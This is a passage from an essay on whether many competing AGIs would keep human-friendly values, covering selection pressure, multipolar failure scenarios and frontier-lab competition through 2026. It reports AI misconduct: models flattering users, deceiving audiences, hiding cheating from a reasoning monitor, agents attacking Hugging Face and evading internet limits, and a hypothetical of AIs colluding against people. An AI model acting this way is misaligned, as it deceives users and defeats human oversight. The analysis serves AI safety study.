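The conditions for selection are so easy to meet that they reveal little about what it would favour. Hendrycks thought it would favour selfishness, by which he meant behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. His main example is a company that tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law, while a competitor tells its AI never to break it. The first AI can do everything the second can and more, so it will generally do better. But this is true only if breaking the law is still profitable after fines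 and lost customers, which depends on how well people enforce the law. Hendrycks replied that enforcement also selects for hiding violations. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software changed how the engine ran during a test, and an AI could likewise behave well only when it recognised a test.

Hendrycks based the three conditions on the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. Let *z* be a trait, here the share of its growth that an AI spends on people. Let *w* be the number of successors an AI leaves, *W* the average of *w*, and *d* the change in the trait between an AI and its successors. Then

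*change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(wd)/W*.

The first term is the effect of selection, which is negative if AIs that spend more on people leave fewer successors. The second term is the effect of imperfect copying, or drift.

Suppose one AI spends 10% of its resources on people and leaves two copies, and another spends nothing on people and leaves three. Selection lowers the average from 5% to 4%. If both copies of the first AI had also slipped from 10% to 9%, the average would be 3.6%, and the further drop of 0.4 percentage points would be due to drift.

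Selection also works faster on a more varied population, so the differences that make AGIs a better check on one another would speed up any erosion of their values.

In 2025 the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI development so far looks more like the domestication of animals than like evolution in the wild. People selected dogs partly for obedience, and developers and customers can select AIs for it too, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how long people will keep selecting AIs and whether they will choose well.

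### What customers select

Some recent evidence suggests that people don't always choose well. In 2025 Batu El and James Zou of Stanford trained language models to win over simulated audiences. The training increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. On simulated social media, it increased engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 189%, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. However, the audiences were also language models, and real customers might notice more of the deception or complain later.

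The same year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving someone. In their experiments, real people rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. A developer who followed only its customers' preferences would therefore end up with models that flatter.

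OpenAI came close to doing this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. That August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but brought GPT-4o back for paying customers because so many users protested. Hendrycks had predicted that AIs people were reluctant to switch off would be more likely to survive. GPT-4o stayed available for another six months, which required no planning by the model, before OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

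These examples support the claim that selection already acts on AIs and can reward bad traits. They also show that people noticed and stepped in, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. Selection can favour different traits in different settings, as it did in the evolutionary tournaments among language models.

### Companies that no longer need people

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes several scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine causes it. Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean one that would continue in much the same way if different agents replaced those involved.

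One story begins with software that helps managers run companies. Companies close deals faster when they automate more, so others follow. Automated firms in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing start trading mostly with one another, until this "production web" no longer needs anything from outside. Board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them happy. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are harming people, their facilities are too well defended and too essential to basic needs to shut down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

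Critch's scenario depends on companies that would each slow down if they could trust the others to do the same, whereas the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe depends mainly on people losing their bargaining power.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked at what point in the story an aligned company would go wrong. He argued that it would automate and invest as hard as its rivals but could still spend the proceeds on its shareholders. If food and oxygen were running out, its AI chief executive would warn the board and work as hard to secure them as other AIs worked to secure electricity. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the companies in the story were simply misaligned. She added that an aligned AI could be assigned to design better ways for AIs to cooperate.

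Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. At first the AI chief executive consults the board often, which keeps it close to what the board wants. But the consultations slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to decide more by itself. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can stop first without falling behind. Critch also warned against treating "almost aligned" as "aligned". If each successive decision kept 99.99% of the board's intentions, 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million.

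That calculation assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, which is the point in dispute. A board that checked the company's course once a year would catch many errors. Critch argues that competition would wear away the yearly check too.

They agreed that looking after people would cost very little in the long run, but Critch thought that even a small cost could matter early on, when companies that cared only about growth could quickly overtake the rest. A variant of the earlier arithmetic shows why timing matters. Suppose an AGI spends a fixed amount *F* each year on people instead of a fixed share of its growth. If it starts with resources *y₀* and would otherwise grow at a rate *r*, it settles at a fraction

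*1 − F/(r y₀)*

of the size of a rival that spends nothing. An AGI with 100 units that gains 10 in its first year and spends 1 a year on people ends up permanently 10% smaller than the rival, however long they compete. If it has to spend 9 a year, it ends up ten times smaller. If it has to spend more than 10, it shrinks.

Committing a fixed amount of resources to supporting people would put an AGI at a competitive disadvantage almost entirely at the start, when AGIs are small and the number of people to support is already large. Ten billion people using 10 kilowatts each would need 100 trillion watts, five times what humanity uses now but less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Supporting them would take the smallest share of an AGI's resources after the most competitive period was over. An AGI that promised people a steady share of its growth would keep falling behind rivals that didn't.

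### Growing first and spending later

Carl Shulman replied to Hanson in 2012 that an agent with good values doesn't have to devote resources to them while it is competing. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising the universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, and the Locusts only want to spread. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians could travel almost as fast as the Locusts until they had reached the last accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy people.

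The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end of the race. Shulman estimated that this might slow them by a trillionth, because a probe already needs engines, factories and huge stores of data. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, much less than the effect of chance differences in the distances between stars. In an endless universe, even that slight slowing would eventually be fatal, but the race ends because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach.

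Hanson accepted this for colonists who hold a large part of the initial frontier and are patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else until the end. He noted that such patience takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another reader objected that settled places would need defending, which might use up everything they produced. Shulman thought the distances between stars made that unlikely.

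AGIs on Earth would live next to one another, without that protection. An AGI that values people who are already alive also can't put off feeding them, though it could put off building a happy civilisation for a billion years. If AGIs doubled in size every year, growing first until they used all the Sun's light would take 44 years, and people would need food, air and space throughout. Shulman's reply works well for the long-run future but much less well for the present population.

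Christiano made a more general version of the reply in 2019. In some board games, such as Hex, an extra move never hurts. The second player therefore can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano argued by analogy that if people and aligned AIs start with 99% of the world's resources, they can copy whatever the unaligned 1% does to gain influence, and so keep about 99% of it. They would aim to hold "flexible" influence, such as money or territory, which they could later put to any use.

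Christiano presented this as an assumption and looked for ways it could fail. People who care less than others about the distant future will save less and end up with a smaller share of it. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI built to follow its users' present wishes has no long-term goal of its own, so it would have trouble copying an AI that does. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, worried that AIs might be better at pursuing goals that are easy to specify. If AIs were excellent at raising a company's profits but mediocre at improving its customers' lives, the goal of profit would gain influence even if every AI followed instructions.

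Copying also fails when a strategy harms the two sides differently. An AI that doesn't need people can release a virus that kills them, but people gain nothing by releasing one of their own. For these reasons, Christiano's argument is most convincing for peaceful competition between AIs with similar abilities.

### Copying goals exactly

Shulman also argued that computers can resist mutation far better than animals can. A machine can store several copies of its goals and compare them. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a trillion. More copies lower it further.

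Copying goals exactly could remove nearly all of the drift in the Price equation, but selection would continue. If even one AGI cares less about people and grows faster as a result, exact copying preserves its goals just as well.

It also assumes that an AI can copy its goals. The goals of present AIs are spread through billions of numbers, and their developers change many of those numbers with each new version. The blog post *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) uses an example from biology to warn about copies that can change. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material in a test tube with everything it needed for copying and repeatedly moved some of it to fresh tubes. The strands no longer had to infect anything, so shorter ones that copied faster took over, and within 74 transfers they had lost over four-fifths of their length. The post suggests that people may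 likewise feel pressure to discard whatever new technology makes unnecessary, because others will discard it.

Beren Millidge expects AIs' values to drift even if nobody gains by it. AIs in a large society would keep learning from one another and revising their opinions, and almost any random change in their values would move them away from human ones. He also compares AIs that exchange parts of their trained networks to bacteria that swap genes, and says these exchanges could make a whole population change quickly and grow more alike.

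Random drift is slow because many of the steps cancel. An AI that moved one unit in a random direction after each of 10,000 conversations would on average end up about 100 units from where it began. It would move much further if the other AIs all pushed it the same way. The agents on Moltbook showed little influence of this kind, but few current agents keep learning in the way Millidge has in mind.

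### Agreements to limit growth

AGIs that want to keep their values could agree to remove the advantage of abandoning them. Bostrom suggested taxing agents that care only about growth and subsidising the others. If every AGI had to give 10% of its growth to people, the ones that wanted to give it anyway would not be at a disadvantage.

Such an agreement could survive some hold-outs. The table gives the number of doublings before AGIs that reinvest everything hold half of all resources.

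| Hold-outs' share at the start | Others spend 1% | Others spend 10% | Others spend 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 317 | 32 | 6 |
| One in a hundred | 663 | 66 | 13 |
| One in a million | 1,993 | 199 | 40 |

If the members spend 10% on supporting people and the hold-outs start with 1% of everything, the hold-outs would have about 18% by the end of the Sun's 44 doublings. So a good agreement would not need to be perfect, as long as the hold-outs grew peacefully and supporting people never took much more than 10%.

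But the AGIs would need to monitor one another's growth, make promises they couldn't break, and punish any that cheated. Hendrycks favoured something like this, which he called an AI "Leviathan" after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. AIs would band together, with people's help, against any that tried to dominate the rest. He admitted that this would be useless against one AI stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if the members colluded against people.

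The same abilities would let AGIs agree to give people nothing, and punish any AGI that wanted to be generous. Drexler's precautions against collusion, such as limited communication, would also prevent AGIs from making and enforcing a treaty on growth.

Hendrycks's answer was to keep the Leviathan dependent on people, as reef corals and the algae inside them depend on each other. He conceded that this dependence would be artificial, because people would have little to offer advanced AIs, and that selection would favour AIs that found a way around it.

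A treaty that bound every AGI and stopped anyone from building one outside it would nearly meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even without a ruler. Bostrom thought only a singleton could reliably control evolution. Someone who prefers a society of AGIs because it has no dominant power must therefore accept some erosion of values, or hope that the growth runs out before the erosion goes far.

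People could also impose the limits themselves while they still own the chips and power stations. Rich countries spend around a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes, and for decades they have competed with countries that spend much less. Some of that spending makes workers healthier and more productive, which would matter less if AGIs did the work, but much of it goes to retired people. Governments can afford this partly because companies can't easily escape the taxes, and AGIs that could copy themselves abroad might escape them more easily.

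Hendrycks also advised against giving AIs rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs spread. The property rights that Salib, Goldstein and Assadi propose would limit that power, since an AI that owned its earnings could pay for copies of itself and would depend much less on whether customers liked it.

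## How the frontier since 2023 compares with the early predictions

As of December 2026, people still decide which AIs spread and direct most of what those AIs do. Companies train the models, customers choose among them, and staff can switch them off. The balance of power at the frontier is between companies, so it is only a partial test of the early arguments about societies of AGIs.

Neither side made dated forecasts. Goertzel and Pitt described conditions they wanted, and Yudkowsky argued that one project could pull ahead. But each side had a picture of how AGI would arrive, and the table compares both with the record so far.

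| Early expectation | Side | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several builders of similar strength | Many AGIs | Held, among a few American companies |
| Systems closely tied to the internet and to people | Many AGIs | Held |
| Minds that other AIs can read | Many AGIs | Failed for trained networks, partly held for reasoning in words |
| Broadly shared ethics | Many AGIs | Too early to judge |
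| Slow early self-improvement, with people involved | Many AGIs | Held for about a decade, now weakening |
| Open development | Many AGIs | Failed at the front, held some months behind it |
| No effective ban on AGI | Many AGIs | Held |
| AIs that correct one another | Many AGIs | Too early to judge |
| A small project takes the lead | Single system | Failed |
| One system pulls suddenly out of reach | Single system | Has not happened, too early to judge for AGI |
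| Rivalry discourages caution | Single system | Partly held |

### Who has led, and for how long

Epoch AI, a research group that collects test results for AI models, worked out which model scored highest on its Capabilities Index at each date since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

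The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 may have been an outlier, or that competition may have become fiercer, with new leaders emerging faster and by smaller margins. Both could be true.

Epoch counts a change of leader even when a company replaces its own leading model, so the lead changes less often when models are grouped by company. By the scores in Epoch's July 2026 table, an OpenAI model ranked first from September 2024 to the end of June 2026, except for two periods of about three weeks when a Google model did. But OpenAI's lead stayed small. Hanson expected something like this, because he thought information leaks would keep competitors close.

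The next table lists one strong model from each of nine companies in the July data. It gives each gap in months, based on Epoch AI's finding that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Company | Country | Model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.2 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5.3 |
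| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5.8 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7.3 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 9.9 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 10.6 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. Epoch's confidence intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro (about 158 to 170) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 153 to 163) overlap. In an earlier edition of the data, which Epoch AI used in May, the same Gemini model scored 156.6, enough to put Google on top for two weeks in early 2026. Companies have released stronger models since July, and some don't release their best ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appears in the July list without a score.

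### Countries and open models

The nine companies come from two countries, the United States and China. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Goertzel and Pitt favoured open development, and its nearest equivalent today is the open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. The developer usually keeps the training data and much of the method private. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

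The four-month estimate of the lag between open and closed models is generous to open models, because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, which takes about seven months to close at 14 points a year. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so the actual lag may be longer than these figures.

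Followers stay close partly by learning from the leaders' models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on its answers. This is a leak of the kind Hanson had in mind, but followers can learn this way only from models that the public can use. If the leading companies kept their strongest systems for internal research, the gap could widen without any sudden breakthrough.

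### Who has the chips

Companies with equally good models may still differ greatly in power, because running a model takes chips. A company with 300,000 chips can run three times as many copies as one with 100,000.

Computing power is spread less evenly than test scores. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total. In that sample, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%. Companies owned 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. The sample probably misses more in China than in the United States, which would exaggerate the gap between them.

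The supply chain is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and it depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits. Some rivals also have financial ties to each other. In 2025 Google owned about 14% of Anthropic and supplied it with chips, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI. The nine builders are therefore not fully independent of one another.

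Whoever controls a bottleneck can hold a rival back, and the American government is trying to do that to China with advanced chips. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule announced on 16 November 2026 aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies with American headquarters are exempt. President Trump suggested that week that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

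A deliberate lag of that size works against parity. It may suit someone who wants a single careful leader, but it also gives the lagging country a reason to fear what the leader will do.

### What the gaps would mean for power

How much a lead matters depends on how fast capability doubles. METR tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take to do them. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were closer to four months.

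The table applies the earlier formula, 2^(*L*/*d*), to the measured gaps. The last column gives the results if AIs sped up AI research so much that capability doubled every two weeks.

| Gap | Doubling every 4 months | Every 89 days | Every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median time at the top) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 11 |
| Four months (open-weight models) | 2 | 2.6 | about 400 |
| Seven months (Chinese models) | 3.4 | 5.3 | about 38,000 |

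At present rates, two close rivals could together match a leader seven weeks ahead, assuming their capabilities add together. Matching a leader seven months ahead would take four equal rivals at the slower doubling time and six at the faster one. If capability doubled every two weeks, matching even a seven-week lead would take a dozen.

The length of task a model can do is only a rough guide to its power, since a model that can work alone for twice as long does not have twice the influence. Still, the table shows why today's closeness is weak evidence about a hard takeoff, because the growth rate may change. METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, which suggests that the rate is already changing, though nothing measured so far approaches two weeks.

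### A small project pulling ahead

The record since 2023 counts most against the idea that a small group with ordinary resources would build the first powerful AI. OpenAI had only about 375 employees at the start of 2023, but Microsoft had paid for much of its computing. In Epoch AI's July table, the estimated number of arithmetic operations used in training rises from about 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. A speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 is 5 × 10^26, roughly 1,600 times the GPT-3 figure.

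Models trained with more computation did not always score higher. Grok 4 scored 147.1, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 a month later with perhaps an eighth of the training computation. Eight and a half months after GPT-5's release, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 0.3 points of it with about a seventh of its computation. Better methods can make up for less computation, so Yudkowsky's scenario is still possible, but so far they have mostly helped smaller developers catch up with the leaders.

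GPT-4's year in front is the closest thing to a sudden lead since 2023. OpenAI gained customers and money from it but no decisive strategic advantage, because GPT-4 could neither improve itself much nor act for long without help. Yudkowsky's argument was about an AI that could do both. The companies have disproved his picture of a small project, but they have not yet built a system that could test the rest of his argument.

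### The internet and the people on it

Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGIs to develop while connected to what they called the Global Brain. They imagined an AGI that could search the web, consult databases and learn ethics from the players of online games. Present models are connected more broadly than this. They learn first from a large part of the text on the internet, then from people's ratings of their answers, and hundreds of millions of people talk to them.

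They also suggested using the internet to collect a consensus about human values and building it into an AGI's highest goals. Anthropic tried something similar in 2023. It and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a small model on the result. This was a side experiment, and the companies write the main rules for their products themselves. The ratings that shape those products favor what users like, which has sometimes included flattery.

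Connection to people and the internet also proved less protective than Goertzel and Pitt hoped. They thought an AGI in contact with many people would be less likely to go astray as it developed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they had learned from human writing and had never been cut off from the internet for long.

### Readable minds and shared ethics

Goertzel and Pitt hoped AGIs would read one another's thoughts, but the leading models store knowledge in billions of trained parameters that no person or AI can read in any detail.

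Since late 2024 many models have reasoned in words before they answer. This accidentally revived one part of the idea, because another model can read those words. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o look for cheating on programming tasks by a stronger model. It caught 95% of the cases when it could read the stronger model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the stronger model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

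The written reasoning can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning, partly to protect its methods from competitors, so an AI built by a rival would have less to read than GPT-4o had.

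The ethical rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models look similar. Both companies tell their models to be honest, to refuse help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and not to undermine human oversight. Similar rules do not guarantee similar behaviour, and the best evidence on whether the models behave alike comes from the companies' tests of each other's models.

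### Companies checking companies

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 flattered users to some extent. In one test of factual knowledge, OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

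The exercise largely fit Brin's idea of reciprocal accountability, since each company had a motive to find the other's faults and both published the results. The arrangement was also limited, because both companies chose to take part, tested models already on sale, and could have stopped at any time. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow safety tests.

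Companies also restrain one another in more ordinary ways. Customers can leave for a rival, staff can take their knowledge elsewhere, and competitors can use one company's scandal to win business. None of this requires an AI to do anything. It shows that several builders can keep one another in check while people run them and courts have authority over them, as Hanson and Brin expected. It is little evidence of what the companies' AIs would do to one another without people in charge or courts.

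### AIs checking AIs

AIs already check other AIs, but the people who run them choose the tasks, read the results and decide how to respond. Companies use models to filter dangerous requests, grade other models' answers and flag suspicious behaviour by agents. Anthropic used an AI auditor in its tests of OpenAI's models.

Goertzel and Pitt hoped that AGIs would correct one another unprompted. No laboratory has reported this happening outside an experiment, and none of the agents in the July attack is known to have tried to warn people.

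A model can also do well as an assigned monitor without being likely to report other models unprompted. GPT-4o caught another model's cheating because that was its whole task. Today's arrangement provides almost no evidence about whether models would report one another without such a task, or whether people would listen if they did.

### The pressure to race

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. On the July scores, Anthropic and OpenAI were about a week apart. That condition is hard to meet when the leaders are so close, so the parity that the many-AGI side hoped for also weakened the pledge to pause, as Bostrom's side would have expected.

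The evidence became more mixed over the next few months. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. That hold lasted until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models with tools after an agent got round limits on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's results in internal safety tests.

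Most of these pauses followed a problem inside the company that paused. They were also short enough that the companies lost little ground. Two weeks of progress adds about half a point on Epoch's index, which is more than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in July but far less than the uncertainty in either score. A six-month pause would set a company back 7 points and could drop a leader behind Google and Meta.

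The earlier model of two racing projects helps explain why companies sometimes stop anyway. It scored a disaster the same as losing, but a company whose agents break into another company also faces investigators, lawsuits and angry customers. Suppose causing a disaster lowers a project's score by 0.5, when a safe win is worth 1.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Project tests** | 0.425 | 0 |
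| **Project skips** | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Testing is now the better choice for a project only if its rival also tests. Each project will therefore test only while it believes the other is testing, which makes evidence about rivals valuable.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for such evidence in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal regardless of what others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

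METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 gives an idea of what evaluators can do inside a company, though both companies had a say in what the public saw. The assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, longer than the median model has stayed at the top. Goertzel and Pitt wanted progress slow enough for people to rethink their ideas about safety at each stage, and by that standard progress is already too fast.

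### Washington and Beijing

Goertzel and Pitt's prediction that governments would not effectively ban AGI has held so far. They expected an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would make the public and politicians think human-level AI was close, and thought that the negotiations that followed would move more slowly than the technology. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably comes closest to such a moment, and no major country has banned AGI research since.

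Their doubt that a law could distinguish the early stages of AGI from ordinary software has aged less well. Legislators now draw a rough line based on the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and a 2025 California law sets its threshold at 10^26. Better methods can make these thresholds obsolete. For example, Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training used slightly less computation than the European threshold, yet its score is close to GPT-5's.

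The United States and China have begun to talk about the risks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to start a dialogue that would meet by November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

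Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted both countries to keep AI under human control.

An incident channel could reduce one danger the Foresight group described, that a government might attack because it wrongly believes a rival's AGI is about to take over. It would help less if the belief were correct. Neither government has announced a way to check the other's laboratories, and an agreement on autonomous weapons is especially hard to verify because a weapon under human control can look just like one that isn't.

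The two leaders remained far apart on the rest. At the Asia-Pacific summit that day, Trump said the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi has called for countries to cooperate on open-source AI, which would also help developers outside the United States. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The new American rule on overseas data centres took effect the day the two men met.
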